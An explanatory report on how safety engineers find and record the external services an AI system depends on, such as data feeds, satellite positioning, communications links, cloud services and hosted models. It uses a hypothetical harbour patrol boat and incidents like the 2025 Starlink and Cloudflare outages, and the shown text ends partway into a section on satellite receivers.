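# Mapping the critical external dependencies of AI systems in safety assurance records

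## Safety assurance records and the outside services an AI system relies on

AI systems rely on services that other organisations run. A ship or a delivery robot may take in weather data, fix its position from satellites, send messages over a phone network and send questions to an AI model on another company's computers. Each of these services is an external dependency, which means something the system needs in operation that the organisation responsible for its safety does not control. If a supplier has an outage or changes its product, the system is affected whether or not its owner planned for it. Safety engineers therefore look for these dependencies before a system enters service and record what happens when each one fails. Their findings go into the safety assurance record, the set of documents that justify using the system.

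A hypothetical uncrewed harbour patrol boat shows how much of what an AI system relies on can lie outside it. The boat's vision model, a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images, runs on board. The boat finds its position from satellites, and a supplier sends it ship traffic and weather data. Satellite and cellular links connect it to a remote operator ashore. Its route planner runs in one cloud region, which is a group of a cloud company's data centres. A language model hosted by another company turns port radio messages into limits on the route, such as a basin to avoid until noon. Real boats of this general kind include the 24-foot Corsair, which the American builder Saronic offers for port and harbour security, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports*.

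### The documents in the record

The main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers wrote safety cases long before anyone applied them to modern AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that a patrol boat stops before it hits a moored vessel. Evidence might be the results of stopping trials. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it deserves the closest reading, because trials on a calm day support the claim only if the boat also stops in time with a following wind.

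The hazard log is a running list of hazards, which are situations that could harm people, property or the environment. It records each hazard's causes, its controls and who is responsible for those controls. For the patrol boat, one hazard could be entering a basin closed for diving. The entry would give a cause (the language model misses the closure in a radio message), a control (a person ashore checks new route limits) and the name of whoever must keep that control working.

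A model card describes a single trained model: who built it, what data it learned from, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it performs badly. A system card does the same for the whole system, including the software around the model, the services it calls and the people who supervise it. Companies use the two names loosely, so readers need to check what a card covers before relying on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for the ministry's staff, requires every model built for real use to come with enough information for people to judge the risk of using it. It recommends including the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Anyone reusing an existing model must first make sure they have this information, which can be difficult when the model's supplier publishes little.

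The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which tests have shown that a system works acceptably. For a boat, the obvious conditions are wave height, visibility and traffic. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, also includes available resources and component failure in each system's domain. Under the code, the operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can do, should cover connectivity as well. The code is non-mandatory and applies to cargo ships, so it doesn't bind a patrol boat's owner, but its vocabulary is useful and its approach is right for dependencies. If the boat needs mobile coverage to be safe, the stated conditions should include that coverage alongside the weather.

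The record ends with the dependency register, a table that lists each external dependency with its owner, evidence, fallback and failure cases. A fallback is how a system or its operators carry on, or stop safely, when a dependency fails. A failure case describes one way a dependency fails, what the system then does and what harm could follow.

### How a reviewer reaches a decision

A reviewer decides whether a particular use may go ahead, and may work for a regulator, a customer or the owner's safety department. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the safety case as a way for others to challenge the developers' reasoning, and as support for the decision to grant authority to operate.

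Suppose the patrol boat's owner asks to run patrols at night. The reviewer compares the request with the operational design domain, then takes a relevant hazard from the log, such as a collision with an unlit dinghy. The vision model is the control against that hazard, so the safety case should contain evidence that the model works after dark. If the model card shows that every test image was taken in daylight, the safety case lacks that evidence, and the reviewer can refuse the request or approve daylight patrols only.

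Approval often carries such conditions. The IMO allows a government to issue a provisional certificate that limits a ship under test to a stated area and period. It also allows the government to attach conditions to the ship's later operation. If a change to the ship's systems alters how the ship operates, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that staff must not adopt AI at all in some applications, because the requirements are too imprecise or the behaviour too unpredictable.

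Bloomfield and Rushby also write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its specification. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the design did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. The pattern may not carry over to AI, because aviation is unusually disciplined and checking an AI model against its specification is very hard. But the claim does suggest that a reviewer should spend time checking whether the owner has understood the system's surroundings, including outside services.

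### What counts as an external dependency

In most cases, something is an external dependency if the system needs it while operating and someone other than the system's owner controls it. The patrol boat needs its vision model while operating, but the model is an internal component because the owner holds the file and decides when to change it. The satellite receiver on the mast is also internal, but the signal it picks up is external because the owner doesn't control it.

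The definition excludes things the system needs only during development. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, similarly lists training data and model design among the elements of the design stage, and sensors, data providers and connected IT systems among those active at runtime. If the company that supplied the boat's training images closed, the boat would still detect obstacles, and the owner would notice the loss only when trying to retrain the model. One supplier can serve both development and operation, as when a cloud company rents out computers for training and also runs the route planner, so it is safer to classify each use of a supplier than the supplier as a whole.

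Engineers more often err by leaving things out of the system boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that failures of complex systems often result from drawing this boundary too narrowly, around the machine and the people who work with it directly. A boundary drawn at the patrol boat's hull would leave out the route planner, which the boat needs to plan a patrol. Adelard includes outside AI providers and cloud services in its model of the system for much the same reason.

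External dependencies fall into five classes.

| Class | What comes from outside | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Measurements or records that a supplier sends continuously or on request | Ship-traffic and weather feed |
| Positioning | Signals from which a receiver works out location and time | Satellite positioning |
| Communications | Links that carry commands, video and messages | Satellite and cellular links to the remote operator |
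| Cloud services | Computing or storage on another company's machines | Route planner in one cloud region |
| Third-party models | Answers from an AI model that another company built and often hosts | Language model that turns port radio messages into route limits |

The classes overlap in practice. A hosted language model runs on a cloud service, and a boat can reach a cloud service only over a communications link. The classes are useful mainly because each has its own typical faults, and because an empty class in a list may mean that nobody checked for dependencies of that kind.

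### Five ways a dependency can let a system down

The simplest failure is loss of service. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), the source for this account, is a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents.

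When a service is delayed, its answer is correct but arrives late. A ship moving at 10 knots covers about 300 metres in a minute, so a traffic feed running a minute behind shows the ship about 300 metres from its actual position. Overloaded links are one common cause of delay. Marine Link reports that in Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to hold a solid connection because controlling several boats and flying drones at once took so much data. The Navy's safety report also faulted two other suppliers' equipment, so the load on Starlink was only part of the problem. A long enough delay has the same effect as losing the service, so the owner has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

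Wrong content is information that arrives on time but is false or incomplete. For example, the traffic feed shows a ferry at its berth after it has sailed, or the language model marks the south basin as closed when the port closed the north one.

Unannounced change means the supplier alters the service without telling its users. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on language models that third parties maintain and can update without notice. A safety case normally rests on the assumption that the system in service is the one engineers tested, which a silent update undermines even when the new version is better on average. Updates can also do direct damage. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled Windows computers around the world, as a reason to treat update delivery as a separate source of risk.

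Withdrawal is the deliberate or permanent end of a service. It differs from loss because waiting will not bring the service back. A fallback that lasts an hour may cover an outage, but after a withdrawal the owner needs a replacement. Either the supplier or the customer can end the service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had cut off Starlink for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory. Marine Link also mentions the US Defense Department's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic. In that case the customer ended the relationship, and anyone in the department who had relied on a single AI supplier faced the consequences.

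### Why silent degradation matters more for AI

Safety engineers pay special attention to silent degradation, in which a service keeps answering on time but its answers become wrong or worse. Wrong content and unannounced change often take this form. In the standard vocabulary of dependable engineering, as Bloomfield and Rushby set it out, a fault, such as a bad satellite signal, produces an error, which is an incorrect value inside the system. If nothing catches the error, it can lead to a failure, in which the system departs from the behaviour people expect of it. Silent degradation makes errors harder to catch, because a simple timer can detect a service that has stopped but not one that keeps sending well-formed, false data.

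Conventional software often rejects a missing field or an impossible number and reports the problem. A neural network performs arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives. If fog or a fouled lens spoils the patrol boat's camera image, the vision model may return an empty list of obstacles, just as it would for open water. If the language model receives only half a radio message, it will probably still produce a route limit. Adelard warns that such models generate "plausible yet wrong" output, and that developers cannot in general eliminate this behaviour.

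Adelard adds that models are more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that were scarce in their training data, and that the failure of a connected component can produce such inputs. A failing dependency can therefore put a model in conditions where its developers know least about how it will behave. Adelard also says that tracing an input defect through to its effect on the output is infeasible in models of any complexity, so the defect may go unnoticed.

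AI models differ from ordinary software in degree here. A conventional autopilot will also steer by a false position that looks reasonable, and engineers can put checks around a model to catch unfamiliar inputs. Adelard bases its argument on how models work, not on a count of failures in service. The argument is still a good reason to ask, for every dependency that feeds a model, how anyone would know that the data had gone bad.

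### Staying safe and staying in service

When a dependency fails, a record may have to establish whether the system stays safe and, separately, whether it keeps its capability. Engineers say a system "fails safe" when it goes into a harmless condition and "fails operational" when it carries on with its task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. The train has failed safe, but the operator still has to take it out of service and bears some loss.

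The Navy boats fit this pattern. Marine Link reports halted operations and mentions no collision or injury, so by its account the outage interrupted the Navy's operations but did no physical harm. However, the boats drifted for an hour in a test area off the coast, which is weak evidence that an outage would be harmless in a busy harbour. The importance of continuity also depends on the boat's job. If the hypothetical patrol boat stopped whenever its links dropped, it might never hit anything but could leave the harbour unwatched for hours, which is also a safety problem if the patrol protects people.

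Stopping can also create a hazard. Unlike a halted train, which stays on its track while signals hold back the train behind it, a boat without power drifts with wind and tide, perhaps into a channel where a large ship has no room to turn. An annex to *Workboat Code 3*, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's code for small workboats, requires the owner of a remotely operated boat to assess how long it can acceptably go without a connection and submit that assessment to the agency for approval. If the connection does not return within the accepted period, the boat must enter a safe state suited to its operating conditions. A boat that loses contact must also show and sound "not under command" signals, because it might not give way to others.

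The IMO draws a related distinction between fallback states and unsafe states. A ship that can no longer operate within its limits should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. A ship outside its limits and not in a fallback state is in an unsafe state if the situation could directly cause an accident. A boat that stops in the fairway without a planned fallback may well be in an unsafe state.

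The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's examples of a safe state include dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses the boat's engines or thrusters to hold it in place. This would keep the patrol boat from drifting into the channel. But dynamic positioning usually needs a satellite fix, so a boat that has lost its communications link would then depend on another outside service to stay safe.

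## Finding the external dependencies

A search for external dependencies needs a method, because even people who study AI systems professionally can leave them out. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 papers on how to audit whether an AI system copes with changed conditions. They presented the list to 128 practitioners, whose comments added one requirement missing from the papers, covering external components and supply-chain dependencies. Nobody has rated that addition, so the study is better evidence of a gap in the papers than of agreement on how to fill it.

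To find external dependencies, engineers define the system's boundary, list everything that crosses it in each operating mode, and trace each item to its supplier and then to that supplier's own suppliers. Every method they can use misses some kinds of dependency, so a reviewer should expect the record to name more than one method.

### Fixing the boundary

The boundary separates what the owner controls from what the owner only uses. A practical test is whether the owner could change or repair an item without another company's agreement. By this test, the patrol boat's vision model is inside the boundary and its language model is outside.

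Starting from the job is better than starting from the AI model. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that financial firms often assess an AI model for risk and fairness without linking it to the service that relies on it, because one team governs models, another keeps services running, and they rarely share a register. Shelby reasons from how firms are organised rather than from a count of firms, but the same mistake is easy to imagine outside finance. The boat's job is to patrol the harbour and report what it finds. That job depends on the control room ashore, the people who work there and the dock where the boat receives updates, all of which a boundary drawn around the vision model would leave out.

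Some items are hard to place. A remote operator, for example, belongs inside the boundary if the owner employs them and outside it if a contractor supplies them. The engineers should write the reason for each choice beside the drawing so that a reviewer can dispute it.

### Listing what crosses the boundary

An interface list records what passes through each connection between the system and the outside, in which direction, how often and in what format. A data-flow diagram shows the same connections as arrows between boxes, so those that cross the system boundary are easy to pick out. For the invented patrol boat on an ordinary patrol, this produces a first list of five dependencies: the traffic and weather feed, satellite positioning, the communications links, the cloud route planner and the third-party language model.

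Those five describe only one mode. The engineers have to repeat the exercise for every other mode, including the short and rare ones.

| Operating mode | What the patrol boat needs from outside (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Start-up | A login service, a licence check for the chart software, current charts and a first position fix |
| Patrol | The five dependencies on the first list |
| Update | The suppliers' update servers, and mains power at the dock |
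| Remote assistance | A communications link for video and commands, and a login service for the operator |
| Emergency stop | A communications link if the command comes from shore; nothing if the boat stops itself |

If the emergency stop command comes only from shore, the boat loses it along with its links, just when it may need to stop.

Most projects already have interface lists and diagrams, so checking them takes little effort. They show only the connections the designers knew about, so they can miss one that a bought component opens by itself. They also focus on data, so they tend to leave out dependencies on electricity and people.

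### Working back from control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by contrast starts with the losses analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or program) issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. For each control action, analysts ask how it could become unsafe: the controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for causes, and missing, late or false feedback is a common one.

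An analyst can find dependencies by asking what the controller must know for an action to be safe, and where that knowledge comes from. Suppose the patrol boat's remote operator has to send a stop command when a dinghy crosses ahead. The operator needs live video and must be able to tell that it is live. The control-room software checks this by comparing the time stamp on each video frame with the current time. The stamp comes from the boat's clock, which gets its time from the satellite-positioning receiver. The receiver has to calculate precise time to calculate position.

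Satellite positioning therefore supplies the boat's clock as well as its location. The interface list did not show this because its author had labelled the connection "position". Time becomes a sixth entry on the list of five, with the same source as position. The boat's computers also depend on the clock, because they need the date to check the security certificates that protect the boat's connections.

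STPA takes skilled analysts a lot of time, and its results depend on whether they have drawn the right control loops. It shows what information a controller needs, but not which company provides it. Analysts can also easily miss a licence check, because it plays no part in steering the boat unless it fails and stops the software from starting.

*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes a related technique that is better at finding dependence on people. The analyst breaks a job into tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and uses colours to grade how well the machine and the human can each supply them. A task that only one of them can do is a possible single point of failure. On the patrol boat, only a person can check a new route limit against the original radio message, so the row for that task would show that the boat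 relies on somebody being at the desk. Nagy and Miller accept that the grades are subjective, but they value the technique because it makes the analyst consider each interaction in turn.

### What bills of materials contain

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The latest official guidance on its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partner agencies. It sets out 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the tool that produced it and the date of its last update. The other eight describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, a digital fingerprint of the file, the method used to compute that fingerprint, and the component's relationship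 to others. Under the new guidance, an SBOM should also include transitive dependencies, which are the components that other components need; the 2021 edition covered only top-level dependencies.

An AI bill of materials extends the idea to models and data. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, defines it as a catalogue of models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful element for a dependency search is "system data flow", because its examples include the interfaces of external services that the system uses. An owner who followed the guidance would list the patrol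 boat's language model under models and show the connection through which the boat calls it.

Hosted models fit the format badly. The G7 elements include a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would reveal a substitution. But the boat's owner never receives the file, so the entry must be "unknown" unless the supplier fills it in. CISA acknowledges a similar difficulty with cloud software, which may change so often that delivering a new SBOM each time would overwhelm suppliers and customers. These lists cover what goes into a system, so they would not normally include the harbour's mobile masts or the remote operator.

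### How complete published bills are

Several research teams have measured what bills of materials leave out. In the largest study of AI models, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate bills for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. The tool also scores each bill for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100, and no bill scored above 68.7.

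The basic identifying fields were always present, but only 39.35% of the bills named a dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of them, or 0.22%, had one that went beyond placeholder text. Some fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill, which suggests that the generator may not have searched the right places. Erfan and colleagues recognise that the generator's extraction rules could affect the results. The scores therefore reflect the tool as well as the model publishers, and a buyer who gets the same poor bill will not be able to tell whether the tool or the publisher is at fault.

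For ordinary software, how many dependencies an SBOM tool finds varies with the programming language and whether the project has a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package installed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the output of common SBOM tools with lockfiles. Syft found 43.78% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects and 100% in Rust projects, while Trivy found 32.71% and 83.85%. Without a lockfile, both produced an empty SBOM. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that the tools it tested found fewer than 58.5% of dependencies in real repositories. They also correctly extracted the supplier's name, which is the information most needed to trace a dependency, less than 20% of the time.

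*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), by contrast, found that Syft and Trivy matched the correct answers completely when they had lockfiles. However, the study took its correct answers from the same lockfiles and checked only names and versions. It shows that the tools can copy a lockfile's list accurately, but not that they can find dependencies missing from it.

A bill of materials can also list components without showing how they connect. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) examined 77,092 readable SBOMs from public code archives and found that 52.9% omitted the field for dependencies between components. In a further 8.8%, most components had no link to any other. One automated project produced nearly half of the SBOMs, and excluding them lowered the share that omitted the field to 42.3%. Suppliers under contract might do better, since these were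 files developers had left in public code, some of them years old.

The practical danger is treating a missing link as proof that no link exists. In a small trial on 18 SBOMs, Zięba-Kozarzewski found that a scoring system that did this dismissed 5 of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited. CISA wants recipients to be able to rule out a vulnerability when the SBOM does not list the affected component, but these measurements suggest that few can safely do so yet. An SBOM can justify adding an entry to the dependency list, but it is weak evidence for removing one.

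### Comparing declared and observed dependencies

Declared dependencies appear in documents, while observed dependencies are the ones the running system uses. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) compared the two for 1,000 software projects that three AI coding agents wrote in four programming languages. For each project, they recorded which packages the agent declared, the installer added, and the program loaded when it ran. They call a package "phantom" if the agent declared it but the program did not need it, and "hidden" if the program needed it but the agent did not declare it.

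The widest gap was between the packages declared and the ones the programs loaded. Agreement between agents on the same task fell as low as 7%, and newer agents did no better. Vangala and Malik chose tasks that needed no external services, so their figures don't measure how often a service goes undeclared. Their terms still work well for services. A phantom dependency would be a weather feed that the boat's documents mention but its software no longer calls, and a hidden dependency would be a login service that nobody wrote down.

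The lists differ partly because installing one software package often installs others that it depends on. In an example from the same paper, a program that declares a single data-analysis package ends up with six installed. AI agents can also find and call outside tools while they are running, according to *AgentFlow* (2026), so a list drawn up beforehand may be incomplete even if its author made no mistake. Documents also become outdated. For example, an engineer who switches to a new weather supplier may never update the diagram.

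Network records are the usual way to observe a running system. Before a program contacts a service by name, it normally asks a directory for the address. A log of these requests shows which services the system tried to reach. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on office computers, describes logs that also identify the program that made each request. According to the study, periodic scans can miss short-running agents that continuous logging would catch. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually leaves its destination visible.

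Traffic records also miss some dependencies. They cover only the modes that ran during the recording, so engineers need to capture a start-up, an update and a remote-assistance session as well as a patrol. A log shows the boat connecting to the language model's supplier, but not the cloud company that the supplier uses. Satellite positioning arrives by radio, so it never appears in a network log.

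A blunter check is to disconnect the patrol boat's network links while it is tied up at the dock. Engineers note what stops and after how long, then do the same with the positioning antenna. If something stops and the list doesn't account for it, they have found a hidden dependency. A brief disconnection can miss services that the boat uses only occasionally, because a stored login or a licence that renews monthly will still work after an hour offline. These checks are only meant to complete the list, and separate tests are needed to show that fallbacks work.

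### Dependencies that searches often miss

Time signals are easy to overlook because they usually arrive with something else, as they do on the patrol boat. Identity and login services are easy to overlook because a user or program that has logged in may work for hours without contacting the service again, so the system looks independent of it until the next restart. Licence checks are similar. If a supplier's server fails to confirm a licence, software that is otherwise working can stop.

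If map updates stop arriving, the boat will keep following last year's chart, even across a spot where the port has since built a pontoon. Cutting the network or logging traffic during an ordinary patrol is unlikely to reveal this dependency. The engineers find it by asking what each control action relies on and how that information stays current.

Mains power rarely appears on the list for a vehicle that carries its own energy, but the control room, the mobile masts and the dock all need it, and a mast's backup battery may not last as long as the boat's patrol. The remote operator is often missing from the list because diagrams show a screen or a "control station" instead of a person. If one operator supervises several boats, each boat depends on the others not needing help at the same time.

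AI inside a bought product may be the hardest to find. A camera can use its own neural network to sharpen images before the boat's vision model receives them, and the buyer may not realize the camera contains AI. An update from the camera's maker could change the images the vision model receives. Traffic records will show the connection if the product sends images to the maker's servers for processing, but if all the processing happens on the device, the owner will probably learn of the neural network only by asking.

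### Tracing suppliers' suppliers

Supplier questionnaires can reach what the owner's own instruments cannot. The questions need to be specific enough that a vague answer stands out:

- Which other companies' services must be working for yours to work, and at which sites or in which cloud regions?
- Does any part of the product use an AI model? If so, who built it, which version is it and where does it run?
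- Where does the product get its time, and what does it contact when it starts?
- What would stop if your own internet connection failed?

*What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, separates privacy policies that name an AI provider from those that mention only "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", since general terms leave the third party unidentified. The same distinction works well for judging suppliers' answers. A supplier who writes that it uses "a leading cloud provider" has not answered the question. Even a careful answer may be incomplete, because the person filling in the form may not know what the company's own suppliers use. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted services used by many businesses that had no idea they relied on it.

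Tracing the patrol boat's two communication links shows that they share a dependency. The owner fitted satellite and cellular links so that either could work without the other. The satellite link runs from the boat to a satellite, down to a ground station and over a leased line to a shore site that serves the control room. The cellular link runs through the mobile network to the same shore site, so a power cut there would stop both links. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several things assumed to fail independently. Neither supplier would have reported the shared site, since each knows only its own route, but it shows up when someone draws both routes on one page.

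Tracing has to stop somewhere, because every supplier has suppliers. A workable rule is to trace another step only if the result could change a failure case, a fallback or a choice of supplier. For example, the owner can stop at the local electricity network, because a fault in a distant power station and a fault in a nearby cable would both cut power to the shore site. When one service is supposed to back up another, the engineers should keep tracing both until they find a shared dependency or have good evidence that the two stay separate. Either way, the record should include where the tracing stopped and why.

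Some suppliers will refuse to answer, often for security or commercial reasons. CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they do not have from what they are withholding, and the same distinction is useful in a dependency register. If a supplier does not know which companies it relies on, that is a finding about the supplier. A reviewer may be able to see a withheld answer under a confidentiality agreement. The entry should include the question, the reply and the date.

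The owner should assume the worse case until they know more. For example, if the language model's supplier will not name its cloud region, the patrol boat's owner should assume that the model runs in the same region as the route planner and prepare to lose both at once.

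## How data feeds and positioning signals fail

Once the patrol boat's owner has listed the external dependencies, the engineers need to write a failure case for each way that each one can fail. If they ask only what happens when a feed stops, they will miss silent degradation. It works better to list the conditions the data must meet for the system to use it safely, and then ask what happens if each one is false.

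### Taking a feed's properties one at a time

*Data Safety Guidance*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for people who work on such systems, turns this idea into a method. It lists 23 properties that data may need to have and treats the loss of a property as the usual source of a hazard. Whether a property is lost depends on how the data is used. For example, ship positions that are two minutes old are fine for a port's monthly statistics but dangerous to rely on when steering clear of a ferry.

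Most problems with an outside feed occur because the data is incomplete, inaccurate, late, in an unexpected format or from an unexpected source. The table applies these five categories to the patrol boat's ship-traffic feed, assuming the cloud route planner uses the feed to keep the boat clear of other vessels.

| Property lost | How it might happen (invented example) | What the route planner does |
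|---|---|---|
| Complete | A receiver ashore fails, and every ship behind the headland drops off the list | Treats the water there as empty |
| Accurate | A ferry broadcasts a position 400 metres from its true one | Leaves room for the ferry in the wrong place |
| Timely | Positions arrive three minutes old | Avoids the places where ships used to be |
| Expected format | The supplier renames the heading field, so the boat's software finds it blank and fills in zero | Predicts that every ship is heading due north |
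| Expected source | The connection delivers the supplier's test data | Avoids ships that do not exist and ignores those that do |

The planner returns a route in all five cases, so someone watching only for a crash would miss them all. The blank heading is an example of what the club calls defaulting, where software fills a gap with a value that could also be real. Flagging the field as invalid would avoid the problem.

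A second pass uses guidewords, short prompts such as "partial loss", "too late" and "multiple". They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people from several disciplines examine a system together for hazards. The club matches a set of guidewords to each property. For the traffic feed, "multiple" might suggest one ferry that appears twice, leaving the planner no route between the two copies. "Too much" goes with the club's "Goldilocks" property, which means that the data is the right size.

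Teams using this method can stop too early. In a 2020 HAZOP, participants established that their system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. Discarding one late ship position does no harm, but if the check discards every position for an hour, the boat has no information about the traffic. Error checks can also fail under loads their designers did not expect. The club describes a data link that a broken transceiver filled with random noise. The receiving systems' checks were meant for occasional errors, and several false messages a second got past them.

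Two British incidents in the guidance show how data loss can go unnoticed. In October 2017, a signalling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales stopped supplying trains with speed restrictions after a restart, even though staff had followed the normal procedure. Six trains ran without the data before the driver of a seventh noticed. Some of the restrictions gave people on level crossings time to react to a train. In autumn 2020, officials in England imported Covid-19 test results through a spreadsheet format that holds 65,536 rows. The software discarded the rest without warning, so 15,841 positive results were missing from the totals and nobody traced those people's contacts in the meantime.

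For each loss, the club also asks how directly the loss could lead to an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and whether anyone could prevent, detect or correct the error. The club counts only safeguards that are in place.

### Failure case: stale ship-traffic data

Suppose the traffic supplier loses its connection to the port's receivers, and its server keeps sending the last positions it received. Messages still reach the patrol boat every few seconds, and the route planner treats each position as current. After three minutes, a ferry at 10 knots is more than 900 metres from where the feed shows it, so the planner may send the boat across the ferry's bow while the traffic picture shows plenty of room. The vision model should detect the ferry at close range, but in fog it may do so too late for the boat to stop. The two vessels could collide, or the ferry could have to make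 an emergency turn with passengers aboard.

The failure case should also explain how anyone would notice that the data is old. The engineers need the time at which each ship measured its position, because a newly arrived message can contain an old position. They should ask the supplier to pass that time on. They can also check that ships under way move between messages, and compare the feed with what the vision model detects nearby. When the data is too old, the planner should stop issuing routes that depend on it, and the boat should slow down and alert the remote operator. The acceptable age depends on how fast the port's traffic moves and how quickly the boat can stop.

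The age check relies on the boat's clock, which in turn relies on satellite positioning. If the clock falls behind, old positions look fresh. Even fresh data is incomplete because many dinghies and kayaks carry no transmitter. The planner should therefore never treat a gap in the feed as proof of clear water.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a bad file at Cloudflare caused an obvious failure and a silent one at the same time. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each page request is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model makes this prediction using traits listed in a "feature file". Because bots change their behaviour quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

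According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a certain table, and each column became a feature. The query did not specify which database to look in. That had made no difference before, because it could see only one. The new permissions also exposed an underlying database with the same table, so the query returned duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features and now held more than 200, which was the most the software could accept because it set aside a fixed amount of memory in advance. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit those figures.)

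Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request. The new proxy crashed when it loaded the oversized file, and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score marks a request as automated, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away real people. Customers on the old proxy who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

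The cause of the crash was hard to identify because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was updating its database machines gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine produced it. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports the same pattern in measurements from outside the network, where a test of one site might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, also went down, and the engineers suspected an attack. They had restored an earlier copy of the file by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06. Some customers had restored their sites sooner, from about 11:48, by sending visitors straight to their own servers without Cloudflare's protection.

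The silent failure left less evidence. Cloudflare's graph of the outage counts server errors, so it would not include people blocked because of the old proxy's scores. The company does not say how many there were. Cloudflare's email filter also lost a source of data on internet addresses and became worse at detecting spam, although the company reports no critical effect on customers.

At 13:05, while still investigating, the engineers reduced the damage by moving two of Cloudflare's own services to an older proxy. That proxy had the same problem and helped only because it failed less severely. The patrol boat's owner should check whether any fallback uses the same feed as the system it replaces, because the same bad data can then affect both.

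Cloudflare has since started work on checking the files it generates itself as strictly as files from users. Its remedy on the day was to go back to the last good copy. That works for data that changes slowly, such as a harbour chart, but not for ship positions, because a boat that reused its last good traffic data would itself cause the stale-data failure.

### Withdrawal of a public feed

Users of a free public feed rarely have a contract that stops the supplier from withdrawing it. In late June 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that users would lose microwave data from a group of military weather satellites within days. Microwaves pass through cloud, so forecasters use the data to see the structure of a hurricane, especially at night. The agency postponed the cut-off by a month, and the Defense Department eventually decided to keep supplying the data.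 Hurricane forecasters could use similar instruments on other satellites, though with fewer passes over each storm. The National Snow and Ice Data Center, which used the military data to measure sea ice, switched to a Japanese instrument.

The patrol boat's owner might never hear of a withdrawal like this, because a commercial weather supplier may repackage public data. If one of the supplier's sources ends, the forecasts may keep arriving on time but become less accurate. The failure case should therefore include the supplier's own sources, how much notice the supplier would get if one ended, and whether it would tell its customers.

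### What satellite receivers report during interference

Satellite positioning works by timing radio signals. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. It needs three satellites to find its position and a fourth to correct the error in its own cheap clock. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres. GPS is the American system, and the broader term global navigation satellite system (GNSS) also includes others, such as Europe's Galileo.

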